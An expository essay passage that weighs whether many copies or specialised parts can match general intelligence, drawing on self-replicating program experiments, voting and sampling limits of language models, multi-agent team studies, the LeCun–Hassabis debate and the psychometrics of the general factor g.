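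In those experiments, copying starts without a designer. *Computational Life* (2024), by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes a "soup" of 131,072 strings, each made up of 64 random bytes. Only a few of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions in a tiny programming language. The computer repeatedly picks two strings at random, joins them, runs the result as a program that can overwrite itself, cuts it in half again and puts both halves back. No string gets a reward. Hardly anything happens for a few million interactions, but then some string copies itself over its partner, and its descendants can fill the soup. Copiers took over in 40 per cent of runs within 16,000 rounds. They never appeared in another language the team tried, SUBLEQ, although it can also express any computation. So a world that allows computation doesn't always produce copiers, at least not in the time anyone has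 waited.

Copiers can then merge into larger units. On the early Earth, chemical cycles that reproduced themselves combined with fatty membranes to form the first cells. Later, two kinds of simple cell combined into complex cells, and complex cells combined into animals and plants. Each time, formerly independent things came to depend on one another, and Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue that each combination of living things could compute more than its parts. Several such steps led to human brains, which have about 86 billion neurons each.

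Within the brain, they point to the cortex, the folded outer layer. It is a sheet the size of a large dinner napkin, made up of small, repeating circuits called columns. Evolution could enlarge this sheet quickly by adding more columns. Different areas then specialise in sight, hearing, touch or numbers. One area specialises in reading, and it must have learnt to do so, because writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a reading area.

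Societies also divide up computation among people. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 100 fields wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test on subjects ranging from Roman tombstones to the tendons of hummingbirds. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suspect that a typical person would score close to zero, although humanity as a whole knows the answers. They conclude that humanity is already superintelligent because of its division of labour.

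The cortex is the most persuasive example in this argument, but it's poor evidence for specialised computation. The argument's own proponents say that every area of the cortex starts with the same general way of learning and specialises afterwards. Experts in a society also start as children who could have learnt something else. Copying a general learner many times and letting the copies specialise may well produce more intelligence, but it doesn't follow that copying a calculator would, because a calculator can't learn a new job.

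### Copiers that solve nothing

Later experiments showed that drawing programs at random can find a copier in fewer tries than the soup, if the mix of bytes is right. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that again includes Agüera y Arcas, built a detector that spots a copier when it first appears, before it has spread. The soup produced its first copier after 2.5 million interactions on average. Each interaction can change two programs, so this counts as 5 million programs tested. Drawing strings completely at random took 29 million. When instructions made up half of the bytes on average, random drawing took 450,000. Adding one more useful value to the instructions reduced that to 94,000, about a fiftieth of the number the soup needed.

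The team also limited mergers, in which a program copies a run of bytes that no program had copied together before. Copiers still appeared, though a little more slowly under tight limits, but they could no longer take over the soup. So in this system copiers can arise without merging, but merging helps them spread. Knierim and colleagues still believe that mixing genes is powerful in living things, but they don't think the soup is a good model of it.

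A program that only copies itself doesn't solve anyone's problem. Agüera y Arcas told Cashin-Garbutt that copiers in a changing world would benefit from predicting what happens next, and that this is why intelligence comes along with life. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, tested a related idea in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026). They started with about half a million random programs of 32 bytes each and divided them into 32 groups, each with its own formula to calculate. A program was much more likely to interact with another program if it gave the right result for three test numbers. But a successful program still had to copy itself.

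As the first copiers spread, programs solved fewer formulas. These copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, so they had no room for arithmetic, and they overwrote programs that could do some. Problem-solving recovered only when a more compact copier took over and left most of the bytes free.

Dividing the programs into groups helped, as long as programs sometimes interacted with partners from other groups. Isolated groups solved only the simplest kind of formula, whose graph is a straight line. When 5 per cent of interactions were with partners from anywhere in the population, the groups solved many more formulas, because a program that could calculate an easy formula could spread to another group and become the starting point for a harder one. At 50 per cent, the groups did worse on the hard formulas than at 5 per cent. When the team instead gave the whole population one formula at a time,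 each formula had 32 times as many programs working on it, but these runs never solved more than 15 of the 32 formulas.

This is good evidence that dividing up work can produce solutions that numbers alone do not. The evidence for self-copying is weaker, because programs solved more of the hard formulas when Cicala and colleagues built copying into the system than when the programs had to copy themselves. Copying preserved and spread whatever worked, but the experimenters had to supply the tests that determined what worked.

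### Many tries and many votes

Most copying in computing involves no evolution at all. Somebody runs the same program many times, and the program stays as it was. Suppose each try has a probability $p$ of success and the tries are independent. The chance that all of $k$ tries fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 0.05 and $k$ is 50, the chance that at least one copy gets the right answer is 92 per cent, even though a single copy fails 95 per cent of the time.

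Having many copies suggest answers is only useful to someone who can recognise the right one. That's easy with a combination lock, because the lock opens. Proof-checking software can pick out a valid mathematical proof, and a set of tests can pick out a program that passes them, though the program may still have faults. But if fifty copies suggest fifty different diagnoses for a patient, a doctor still has to work out which one is correct.

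Without a way to check, one can let the copies vote. With 101 independent copies, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=51}^{101}\binom{101}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{101-j}$$

which adds up the chances of exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on up to 101. Copies that are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a majority that is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result about juries in 1785. Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the voters already have, so it makes good judges excellent and bad judges hopeless.

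### Errors that copies share

Both calculations assume that the copies fail independently, and exact copies usually don't. If 101 calculators have the same faulty chip, they will all give the same wrong answer, so the vote won't correct it.

Copying a system doesn't improve its results if every copy fails on the same problems. If a system always solves six problems out of ten and never solves the other four, a vote of 101 copies will be right 60 per cent of the time, not the 98 per cent expected if their errors were independent. If a system always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, fifty tries will solve 5 per cent of the problems, not the 92 per cent expected from independent tries.

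Language models usually fall between these extremes, because they choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed published records of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, attempting 500 competition maths problems 256 times each. A single attempt was right about 27 per cent of the time. The model answered 88 per cent of the problems correctly at least once, but it would almost certainly have done so for all 500 if every attempt at every problem had had that same chance. Choosing the most common answer to each problem was right for only 45 per cent of them, and that figure hardly changed after about 64 attempts.

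So for 43 per cent of the problems, at least one of the model's attempts gave the right answer, but a wrong answer got more votes. More attempts don't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because they only make that answer more certain to win. Voting still did better than a strict majority rule would have. The model gave the right answer more than half of the time on only 20 per cent of the problems, but on many others its wrong answers were spread over many different numbers, so the right answer came first with a minority of the votes.

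Llama-3.2-1B is tiny and old by current standards, and a stronger model would score higher on these problems. But Bay and Yearick found the same gap between finding an answer and choosing it in records of a larger model, which made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of much easier word problems. At least one attempt was right for practically every problem, while the vote was right for 87 per cent.

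Replacing copies of one model with different models still leaves many shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest then available. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what such overlap costs. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $n$ voters, from 0 for independent voters to 1 for identical ones, then together they are worth about

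$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models acting as judges, in which $\rho$ was about 0.39. The nine were worth about two independent judges. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so even a million judges with that much overlap would be worth fewer than three.

### Working at the same time

Copies can also save time by doing different parts of a job at once. The limit here comes from steps that have to happen in order, whether or not the copies share errors. According to a law named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, if a share $s$ of the work is sequential, $n$ copies speed up the whole job by a factor of

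$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{n}}$$

If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten copies make the job about 5.3 times faster and a hundred make it about 9.2 times faster. No number of copies can make it more than ten times faster.

Each payslip can be calculated almost independently of the others, so a million calculators could finish a million payslips in about the time one calculator needs for one. The moves in a chess game can't be divided up this way, because a player can't settle on the tenth move before the opponent has answered the ninth. Speed alone also doesn't widen the range of tasks a system can do. A million calculators still only do arithmetic and can't determine whether an employee deserves a raise.

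### Teams of agents

A division of labour could do more than save time, since each part can concentrate on one kind of work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT compared single AI agents with teams of them. An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web, and decides what to do next based on the results. The researchers tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. In some teams the agents worked separately and a final step joined their results. In others they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did some of both. Single agents got more rounds of work to make up for having no teammates, so that a team couldn't perform better just by doing more work.

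On financial analysis, single agents scored 34.9 per cent on average, and teams with a coordinator scored 63.1 per cent. On planning tasks set in the video game Minecraft, single agents scored 56.8 per cent and every kind of team did worse. Teams whose members worked separately scored 17 per cent.

The logs help explain the difference. A financial question may require news, company filings and other sources, and several agents can look into these at the same time. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in the right places and crafts the wall. The teams divided this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three agents had nothing useful to do. The teams still exchanged messages about the work, which used effort that a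 single agent would have spent on the task.

Differences on the other four sets of tasks were smaller, except that teams whose members worked separately did 35 per cent worse on web research. The best teams did 9 per cent better than single agents on web research and about 6 per cent better on office tasks, while all teams did somewhat worse at fixing software. In general, using a team stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The exact numbers are only a rough guide, because newer models have overtaken all the ones in the study and two of the six sets used only 20 problems each. The contrast between finance and Minecraft will probably last longer, because it depends on whether the work can actually be divided into separate parts.

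There is also a mathematical reason why splitting up a problem can hurt. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call the right answer $Y$, everything that a single agent would know $C$, and the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of it $M$. The messages come from $C$ alone, so they can't contain more information about the answer than $C$ does:

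$$I(Y;C)\geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A perfect reasoner who has $C$ will therefore do at least as well as one who has only the messages, just as someone who has read a book knows at least as much about its contents as someone who has read only a summary. On questions that require linking several facts in sequence, Tran and Kiela found that single agents outperformed teams when both could do the same amount of reasoning.

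The inequality is not a problem when members of a team find new information, as the financial agents did. It also assumes a perfect reasoner, whereas real agents make mistakes in long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests a system designed to avoid such mistakes on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake on each move would finish without error only about 35 per cent of the time. The system treats each move as a separate job. Agents vote on the move until one answer leads by a set margin, and the system discards responses that show signs of trouble. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

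This is about the best result copying can produce, and it works because errors on a single small step are rare and mostly not shared between copies. But a short ordinary program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi, and the researchers already knew how to break the puzzle into moves, so copying and voting only made a known method extremely reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and Tran and Kiela's paper don't really contradict each other. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which models when teams help, points out that the positive and negative results rest on different assumptions about information, communication and computing power.

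### Calculators and experts

Every agent in these teams was a language model that could have attempted the whole task alone. The claim about specialised computation concerns much narrower parts, such as calculators, chess engines and weather models. Would an enormous collection of them be intelligent?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that copying and dividing up computation do not produce intelligence. They point out that a calculator contains many clever methods for different kinds of arithmetic, but nothing in it connects these methods or adapts one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician may be bad at arithmetic and still see that two problems have the same form. Their main example of a shared form is the inverse square law, under which a force or signal drops to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists use this one idea for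 gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", whereas a "vast assemblage of diverse calculators" does more with more, since every new ability requires another part.

They add that people can pass such ideas on in a few words. In one experiment, monkeys and people learnt pairs of symbols that depended on a hidden context. Monkeys needed long training by trial and error before their brain activity reflected the context, whereas people could reach the same pattern within minutes once somebody explained the rule.

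In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Kilov (2026) replies that by this standard most human thinking isn't intelligent. He argues that experts mostly rely on a huge stock of particular patterns. They seem flexible because they have seen so many cases that what looks new to everyone else is familiar to them. If we call such people intelligent, he argues, we should say the same of a machine made of millions of specialised modules, which he calls an "archipelago of experts".

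His best-known evidence is a 1980 experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. They asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had already read a story about a general who couldn't send his whole army down one mined road, so he sent small groups down several roads to meet at the fortress. When the story came as part of a memory test, only 3 of 15 people found the solution, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the connection. In another experiment without a hint, 35 to 43 per cent succeeded. When the experimenters told people to use the story, everyone succeeded in one experiment, and 76 per cent found at least part of the solution in another.

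Professionals often do badly just outside their own field. One study found that only earlier practice on a simulator of keyhole surgery predicted how well surgeons did on it, while their years of practice and number of keyhole operations did not. Radiologists, who search medical images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the most expert players struggled most to adapt. Kilov also recalls that Garry Kasparov once beat an opponent 4–0 at chess, but a month later could only draw 3–3 with him when both had computers to help with tactics. Kilov infers that Kasparov's superiority had come mainly from recognising patterns and calculating, and it would be absurd to say that this wasn't intelligence.

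Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kilov himself cites a study in which simulator scores were a poor guide to performance in real operations, so the simulator may have been a bad test of surgery. Searching for Waldo has little in common with reading an X-ray. And the bridge experts found the new rules hard but kept playing, whereas Stockfish couldn't play by a new rule if someone explained it.

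The tumour experiment supports both sides. Three out of fifteen is a poor result if analogy is supposed to be the essence of human intelligence. But a short instruction was enough to get most people to apply an idea from warfare to medicine, which no instruction could get a calculator to do. This is the kind of easy reuse that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind.

Kilov is also more convincing about finished experts than about how they became experts. A radiologist's skill may be an island, but the same brain learnt to drive, speak and play bridge, whether or not a single general factor underlies these abilities. Even if Kilov is right, he concludes that enough specialised computation would be general intelligence, not that it would beat general intelligence. His archipelago would rank highly because it covers so many tasks, which also means it is no longer a specialist.

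### Assigning problems to specialists

An archipelago of specialised systems also needs a way to send each problem to the right system. The tumour experiment shows how this can fail, because most participants had a usable solution in memory but didn't realise it was relevant. The hint directed them to that solution without adding any information about rays or tumours.

A problem is easy to assign to a specialist when its type is obvious, as when a chess position goes to a chess engine. It is harder when a farmer asks why this year's harvest was so poor. The answer might involve soil chemistry, the weather, a plant disease or a mistake in the accounts, so somebody has to think about the farm before any specialist can start work.

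Chen tested automatic routers, programs that choose which model should answer each question. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models answered 92.3 per cent correctly. A perfect router, which would always choose a model with the right answer if there was one, would have scored 96.7 per cent. Chen tried four real routers, and none achieved a gain distinguishable from zero. One made the results much worse. Another was itself a language model with a summary of each model's strengths, and it sent every question to the best model. Chen's explanation is that the wording of a question reveals very little about which model will get it right.

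These 15 models were all generalists with similar strengths, so choosing between real specialists should be easier. The choice also matters more when the parts differ. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tested teams in which, for example, one model plans and another carries out the plan. Giving each model its stronger role raised accuracy by up to 44 per cent, while swapping the same two models' roles could lower it by 36 per cent.

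A router for unfamiliar problems would have to identify the kind of problem, divide it up sensibly and detect when the specialists' answers didn't fit together. Those are many different tasks, so a good router would already be something of a generalist. Many large language models use a version of this called a mixture of experts, in which a small network sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. The router and the experts learn together, so they are much like the cortex that Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe, a general learner whose parts have specialised.

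The engineer Eric Drexler went furthest in this direction in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposed "comprehensive AI services". He argued that a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job, could together do everything people expect from a superintelligence, without any single agent in charge pursuing its own goals. One of these services develops new services, so the collection can produce a specialist for a problem that no existing one can handle. That would remove the main weakness of Kilov's archipelago, which can't do tasks that fall between its islands. But a collection that can produce a specialist for any new task has learnt to succeed at unfamiliar tasks, so it has general intelligence, even if most of its parts can do only one thing.

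## Is there a general intelligence for specialists to exceed?

Drexler's collection of services can have general intelligence only if general intelligence exists. Some prominent researchers say it doesn't, and that people, the usual example of it, are specialists too. If they're right, it makes no sense to say that a chess engine exceeds general intelligence or falls short of it.

### People as specialists

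Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that we think of ourselves as general because we don't notice what we can't do. They point to Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although programmers found chess far easier to automate. They conclude that tasks come naturally to people because our ancestors depended on them, and that these tasks aren't always the simplest.

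Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult, so chess can't be very hard in itself. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a podcast in which LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote the paper, explained why people are weak at chess. Choosing a move by calculation means searching a huge tree of possible moves and replies, and people lack the speed and memory to do it. He called our impression of being general "simply an illusion".

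The Carlsen example shows that people play chess badly compared with computers, but it concerns skill at one task, not generality. Someone could be mediocre at ten thousand things and still be very general. Chess would be better evidence against human generality if people couldn't learn it at all, but children learn the rules in an afternoon.

Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which many animals do and people can't do well. This example is more relevant, because bats evolved the equipment for it and we didn't. Yet in 2021 researchers at Durham University trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people to click their tongues and use the echoes to judge the size and orientation of objects. Both groups improved over ten weeks. They remained far worse than any bat, which shows a limit on how well people can adapt, but they did learn something that evolution hardly prepared them for.

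### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed, saying "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean a design that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and the large models behind current AI both come close. He doesn't claim that people have universal intelligence, which is the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate, including countless ones nobody will ever encounter. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from.

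Hassabis bases this on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and with the right instructions it can carry out any computation. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper could do the same. But that's a weak reason to call people general, because rule 110, the row of black and white cells in Wolfram's book, can also carry out any computation, and it doesn't learn anything. Turing's result shows that people can follow instructions, but Hassabis needs them to be able to find the instructions too, which is much harder.

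Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

A simple count shows how tiny. Take all the rules that give a yes-or-no answer to 60 yes-or-no questions about something. The 60 questions can have $2^{60}$ different sets of answers, or about $10^{18}$, and a rule can say yes or no to each set. The number of possible rules is therefore

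$$2^{2^{60}}$$

and writing down an arbitrary one takes about $10^{18}$ bits. If a brain has $10^{14}$ connections and each stores 32 bits, it holds about $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits, which is more than 300 times too few. And 60 inputs is very little. A small black-and-white picture has thousands.

The count is correct, but computers have the same limit as people, because an arbitrary rule with 300 inputs would take more bits to store than the observable universe has atoms. Almost all of these rules are also patternless lists of answers that one could only memorise. There is nothing in them to understand, so being unable to learn them isn't a blind spot in any interesting sense. The argument therefore rules out universal intelligence for every physical system but leaves open whether some systems are much more general than others.

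Hassabis has a better argument that doesn't involve Turing machines. People invented chess, modern science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Carlsen doesn't play chess perfectly, but Hassabis finds it incredible that such a brain can play that well.

Goldfeder and colleagues don't really deny this. They write that people, though specialised, can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". The ability to learn a wide range of things, including things none of our ancestors did, is general intelligence in the ordinary sense. According to Benzinga, LeCun himself called the disagreement largely one of words. He objects to using "general" to mean "human-level", and he has a point, because a machine that matched people at everything they do would still have all the gaps that people have.

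At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that machines can't yet do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He was criticising language models, which he considers useless for signals such as video and readings from industrial sensors. His company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative that learns to predict what happens in the physical world, so he has a commercial interest in the criticism. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

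The calculation behind this appears in an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million fibres, at about one byte per second per fibre. For two eyes this gives

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

which is about as much as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison says little about how people become general, though. Children who are blind from birth receive none of those bytes and still learn to talk, reason and find their way about.

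In the same interview LeCun says that the true property of intelligence is solving new problems that one hasn't trained for. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he has also endorsed a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". On that view the ten-year-old is more intelligent than the chatbot because the child copes better with unfamiliar problems. So LeCun rejects the phrase "general intelligence" but keeps a standard much like the one in his paper, under which Stockfish scores zero.

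### What people can learn and chimpanzees can't

Yudkowsky defends generality by comparing people with chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people learn vastly more kinds of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Nobody is born with an instinct for skyscrapers or the theory of relativity, so something in human brains must let people learn subjects that evolution didn't prepare them for. Yudkowsky calls this general intelligence and treats it as a matter of degree. People have much more of it than chimpanzees do, and a machine might have much more than people do.

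He accepts that no mind can solve every problem, and gives an example that supports the case for specialists. A cryptographic hash function scrambles a text so that nobody can feasibly recover it from the result. Suppose someone picks a long random string, scrambles it, and then writes a tiny program that prints the original string. If the hash function is secure, that program solves a problem that no superintelligence could solve without looking inside the program or tricking someone into revealing the answer. The program is a specialist that exceeds every possible generalist at its task, though it only prints a string that its author put in it.

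Yudkowsky argues that such cases don't make generality unreal. People can learn far more than chimpanzees, and that difference is remarkable even if no intelligence is perfectly general and there is only a continuum of systems that solve more and more problems. Similarly, some people are much healthier than others, even though nobody is perfectly healthy.

He also suggests that humans can learn such a broad range of tasks because the tasks have more in common than they seem to. Someone who knows about brains can see that fighting with a spear and steering a ship both involve planning in stages and correcting one's movements from moment to moment, though an ancient Greek would have thought them separate skills. If tasks did not share hidden features like these, it would be a strange coincidence that people outdo chimpanzees at nearly all of them.

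The coincidence has a rival explanation. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden rewards or comparing amounts. They did far better on social problems, such as copying a solution they had been shown. So perhaps people start with one specialised gift, for learning from others, and gain their other advantages from techniques accumulated over centuries.

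This seriously challenges the idea that people are better than chimpanzees at thinking about everything. It's less of a challenge to human generality, because a gift for learning from others works for knots, grammar and calculus alike, so it gives people a wide range whatever it evolved for. The children were also only two and a half, and a test at that age can't show how far apart children and chimpanzees will be at fifteen.

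### One mechanism or many

A forum post, *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, describes two ways a general mind might work. In the "compact" view, one method works well for nearly all real-world problems, so getting better at prediction in one field makes a mind better in others. In the "ensemble" view, there are only narrow methods, and a general mind is good at choosing, combining and creating them. Kilov's archipelago of experts fits the ensemble view.

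The post's best evidence for the ensemble comes from face recognition. Damage to a particular region of the brain can leave people unable to tell faces apart, although they can still tell objects apart. People with a very rare condition can tell faces apart but not objects. Even face recognition isn't fully general. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In another study, white infants could recognise familiar faces from four ethnic groups at three months, but only from their own group at nine months.

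But the post also mentions that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille. This fits Agüera y Arcas and Manyika's account of the cortex as a general learner whose parts specialise.

Neither picture makes general intelligence an illusion. A mind made of narrow parts can have a wide range, just as a hospital can treat many diseases even if each of its doctors treats only a few. Johnson summarises a related argument by a group at the University of California, San Diego, that general intelligence doesn't require mastery of everything, since no individual can do every cognitive task.

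Goldfeder and colleagues refute universal intelligence, but neither Hassabis nor Yudkowsky claims that people have it. Hassabis and Yudkowsky defend the view that people can learn a wide range of things, which Goldfeder and colleagues accept and call adaptability. So there is something broad for specialists to exceed. Neither side settles whether it is a single ability that a system could have more or less of, a question on which psychologists have been collecting data for more than a century.

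### How one factor comes out of many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published the correlations between pupils' marks in different subjects at a small English school. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. French correlated at 0.67 with both English and mathematics, and English and mathematics correlated at 0.64. Pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in practically every large and varied set of mental tests.

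Spearman proposed that each score has two parts, one from a general factor, $g$, that all the tests share, and one that is specific to the test:

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is someone's score on test $i$, $e_i$ is the specific part, and the loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the test's relationship to $g$. If the scores and $g$ are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated to $g$ and to one another, the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings, $r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$. Anyone can then work out the loadings from the correlations. For French,

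$$\lambda_{\text{French}}^2 = \frac{r_{\text{French,English}} \times r_{\text{French,maths}}}{r_{\text{English,maths}}} = \frac{0.67 \times 0.67}{0.64} \approx 0.70$$

A subject's squared loading on $g$ is the share of the variance in its marks that is associated with differences in $g$. It is 70 per cent for French and 64 per cent for each of English and mathematics.

Three tests can't show whether one factor is enough, because some set of loadings will always reproduce three positive correlations like these. A fourth test makes it possible to check. Spearman's pupils also studied classics, which correlated at 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English and 0.70 with mathematics. There are three ways to split four subjects into two pairs, and for each split one can multiply the two pairs' correlations. If there is only one factor, the three products should be equal, because each is the product of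 all four loadings. They come to 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is fairly close for a small school.

School subjects are quite similar to one another, but modern test batteries include more varied tasks, such as remembering numbers, mentally rotating shapes and matching symbols at speed. In these batteries the general factor, $g$, usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities, skills specific to one test, and chance. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 data sets, in which he found a hierarchy with a general factor at the top and broad abilities such as memory and visual perception beneath it.

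The factor also depends surprisingly little on which tests people take, at least among the kinds that psychologists use. Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave 436 adults three different test batteries and extracted a separate $g$ from each. The three versions correlated almost perfectly.

The percentage it explains is less impressive than it sounds, though, because it follows from the correlations by arithmetic. If $n$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the largest single dimension in the scores accounts for a share of

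$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

of the total variation. Ten tests that correlate at 0.4 give 46 per cent. The formula holds whatever produced the correlations, so the percentage can't show that one ability is behind them all.

### Gardner's several intelligences

Howard Gardner's 1983 book *Frames of Mind* is the best-known rejection of a single general ability. Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, and the understanding of other people and of oneself. He later added an eighth, for recognising and classifying things in nature. He drew on evidence from outside ordinary testing, such as brain injuries that destroy one ability but spare others, and people who are extraordinary at music or calculation but have severe difficulties elsewhere. He objected that intelligence tests mostly call on linguistic and logical skills, even when they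 are supposed to measure something else. On this view, psychologists find one factor because they keep measuring one or two intelligences.

Beth Visser and colleagues tested this in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The tests of language, logic, spatial ability, nature and understanding other people all loaded substantially on one general factor. Musical ability was less closely related to that factor, and bodily skill was only weakly related to it. The results support Gardner's view of the skills of dancers and athletes, but not his view of most of the abilities people usually call intelligence.

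His evidence from brain injuries is also compatible with $g$, because the quality of separate parts can be correlated. A disease can damage the heart and spare the lungs, but across a population, people with healthy hearts still tend to have healthy lungs. It is harder to explain why such correlations exist.

### Correlations without a common ability

One answer is that abilities help one another grow. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this in 2006 and called it mutualism, a term from ecology for species that benefit each other. For example, a child who reasons well can guess the meaning of more new words, and the larger vocabulary then helps the child follow more complicated reasoning.

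A version with two abilities shows how this works. Suppose a child's own resources would bring the first ability to a level of $K_1$ and the second to $K_2$, and that these resources are completely unrelated to each other. Suppose also that each ability gains an extra amount equal to $m$ times the level of the other. Once growth has settled down, the levels are

$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1$$

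If $K_1$ and $K_2$ vary equally from child to child, solving these two equations gives a correlation between the finished abilities of

$$r = \frac{2m}{1+m^2}$$

With $m = 0.2$, this is 0.38, about the value found in real tests. A psychologist who tested these children would find a sizeable general factor, although the model contains no general ability. Some direct evidence supports this kind of growth. Rogier Kievit and colleagues twice tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, and found that those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary, and those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning.

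Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway published in 2016, explains the correlations between tests differently. It proposes that every test item requires several mental processes. Some are specific, such as rotating a shape in one's head, and others are needed for nearly every item, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions. Tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of these processes. In the theory, the widely used processes act as a bottleneck, because a failure of attention can spoil an answer even if the person is excellent at rotating shapes. The general factor then summarises the overlap and is not itself a mental process.

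A single underlying ability, mutualism and process overlap can all produce the same table of correlations, so the table alone can't show which explanation is correct. The three theories make different predictions about training and development, so studies like Kievit's are more useful here than another large set of test scores. People's abilities cover a wide range whichever theory is right. But if mutualism or process overlap is right, people may have no single quantity that a chess engine could have more of.

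### Mice, birds and apes

If people and other animals showed the same pattern, $g$ might reflect something basic about brains. Louis Matzel and colleagues reported in 2003 that they had found it to some extent in a group of 56 mice. One factor explained 38 per cent of the differences in the mice's performance on five learning tasks.

Part of the resemblance to the human figure comes from the small number of tasks. With five tasks, the largest dimension must account for at least 20 per cent even if the tasks have nothing in common. By the formula above, 38 per cent corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.23.

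Poirier and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2020 meta-analysis, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, by working with the correlations themselves. The 555 correlations they collected averaged 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They describe this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. Squaring the average shows that performance on one task typically accounts for only 3 or 4 per cent of the differences in performance on another.

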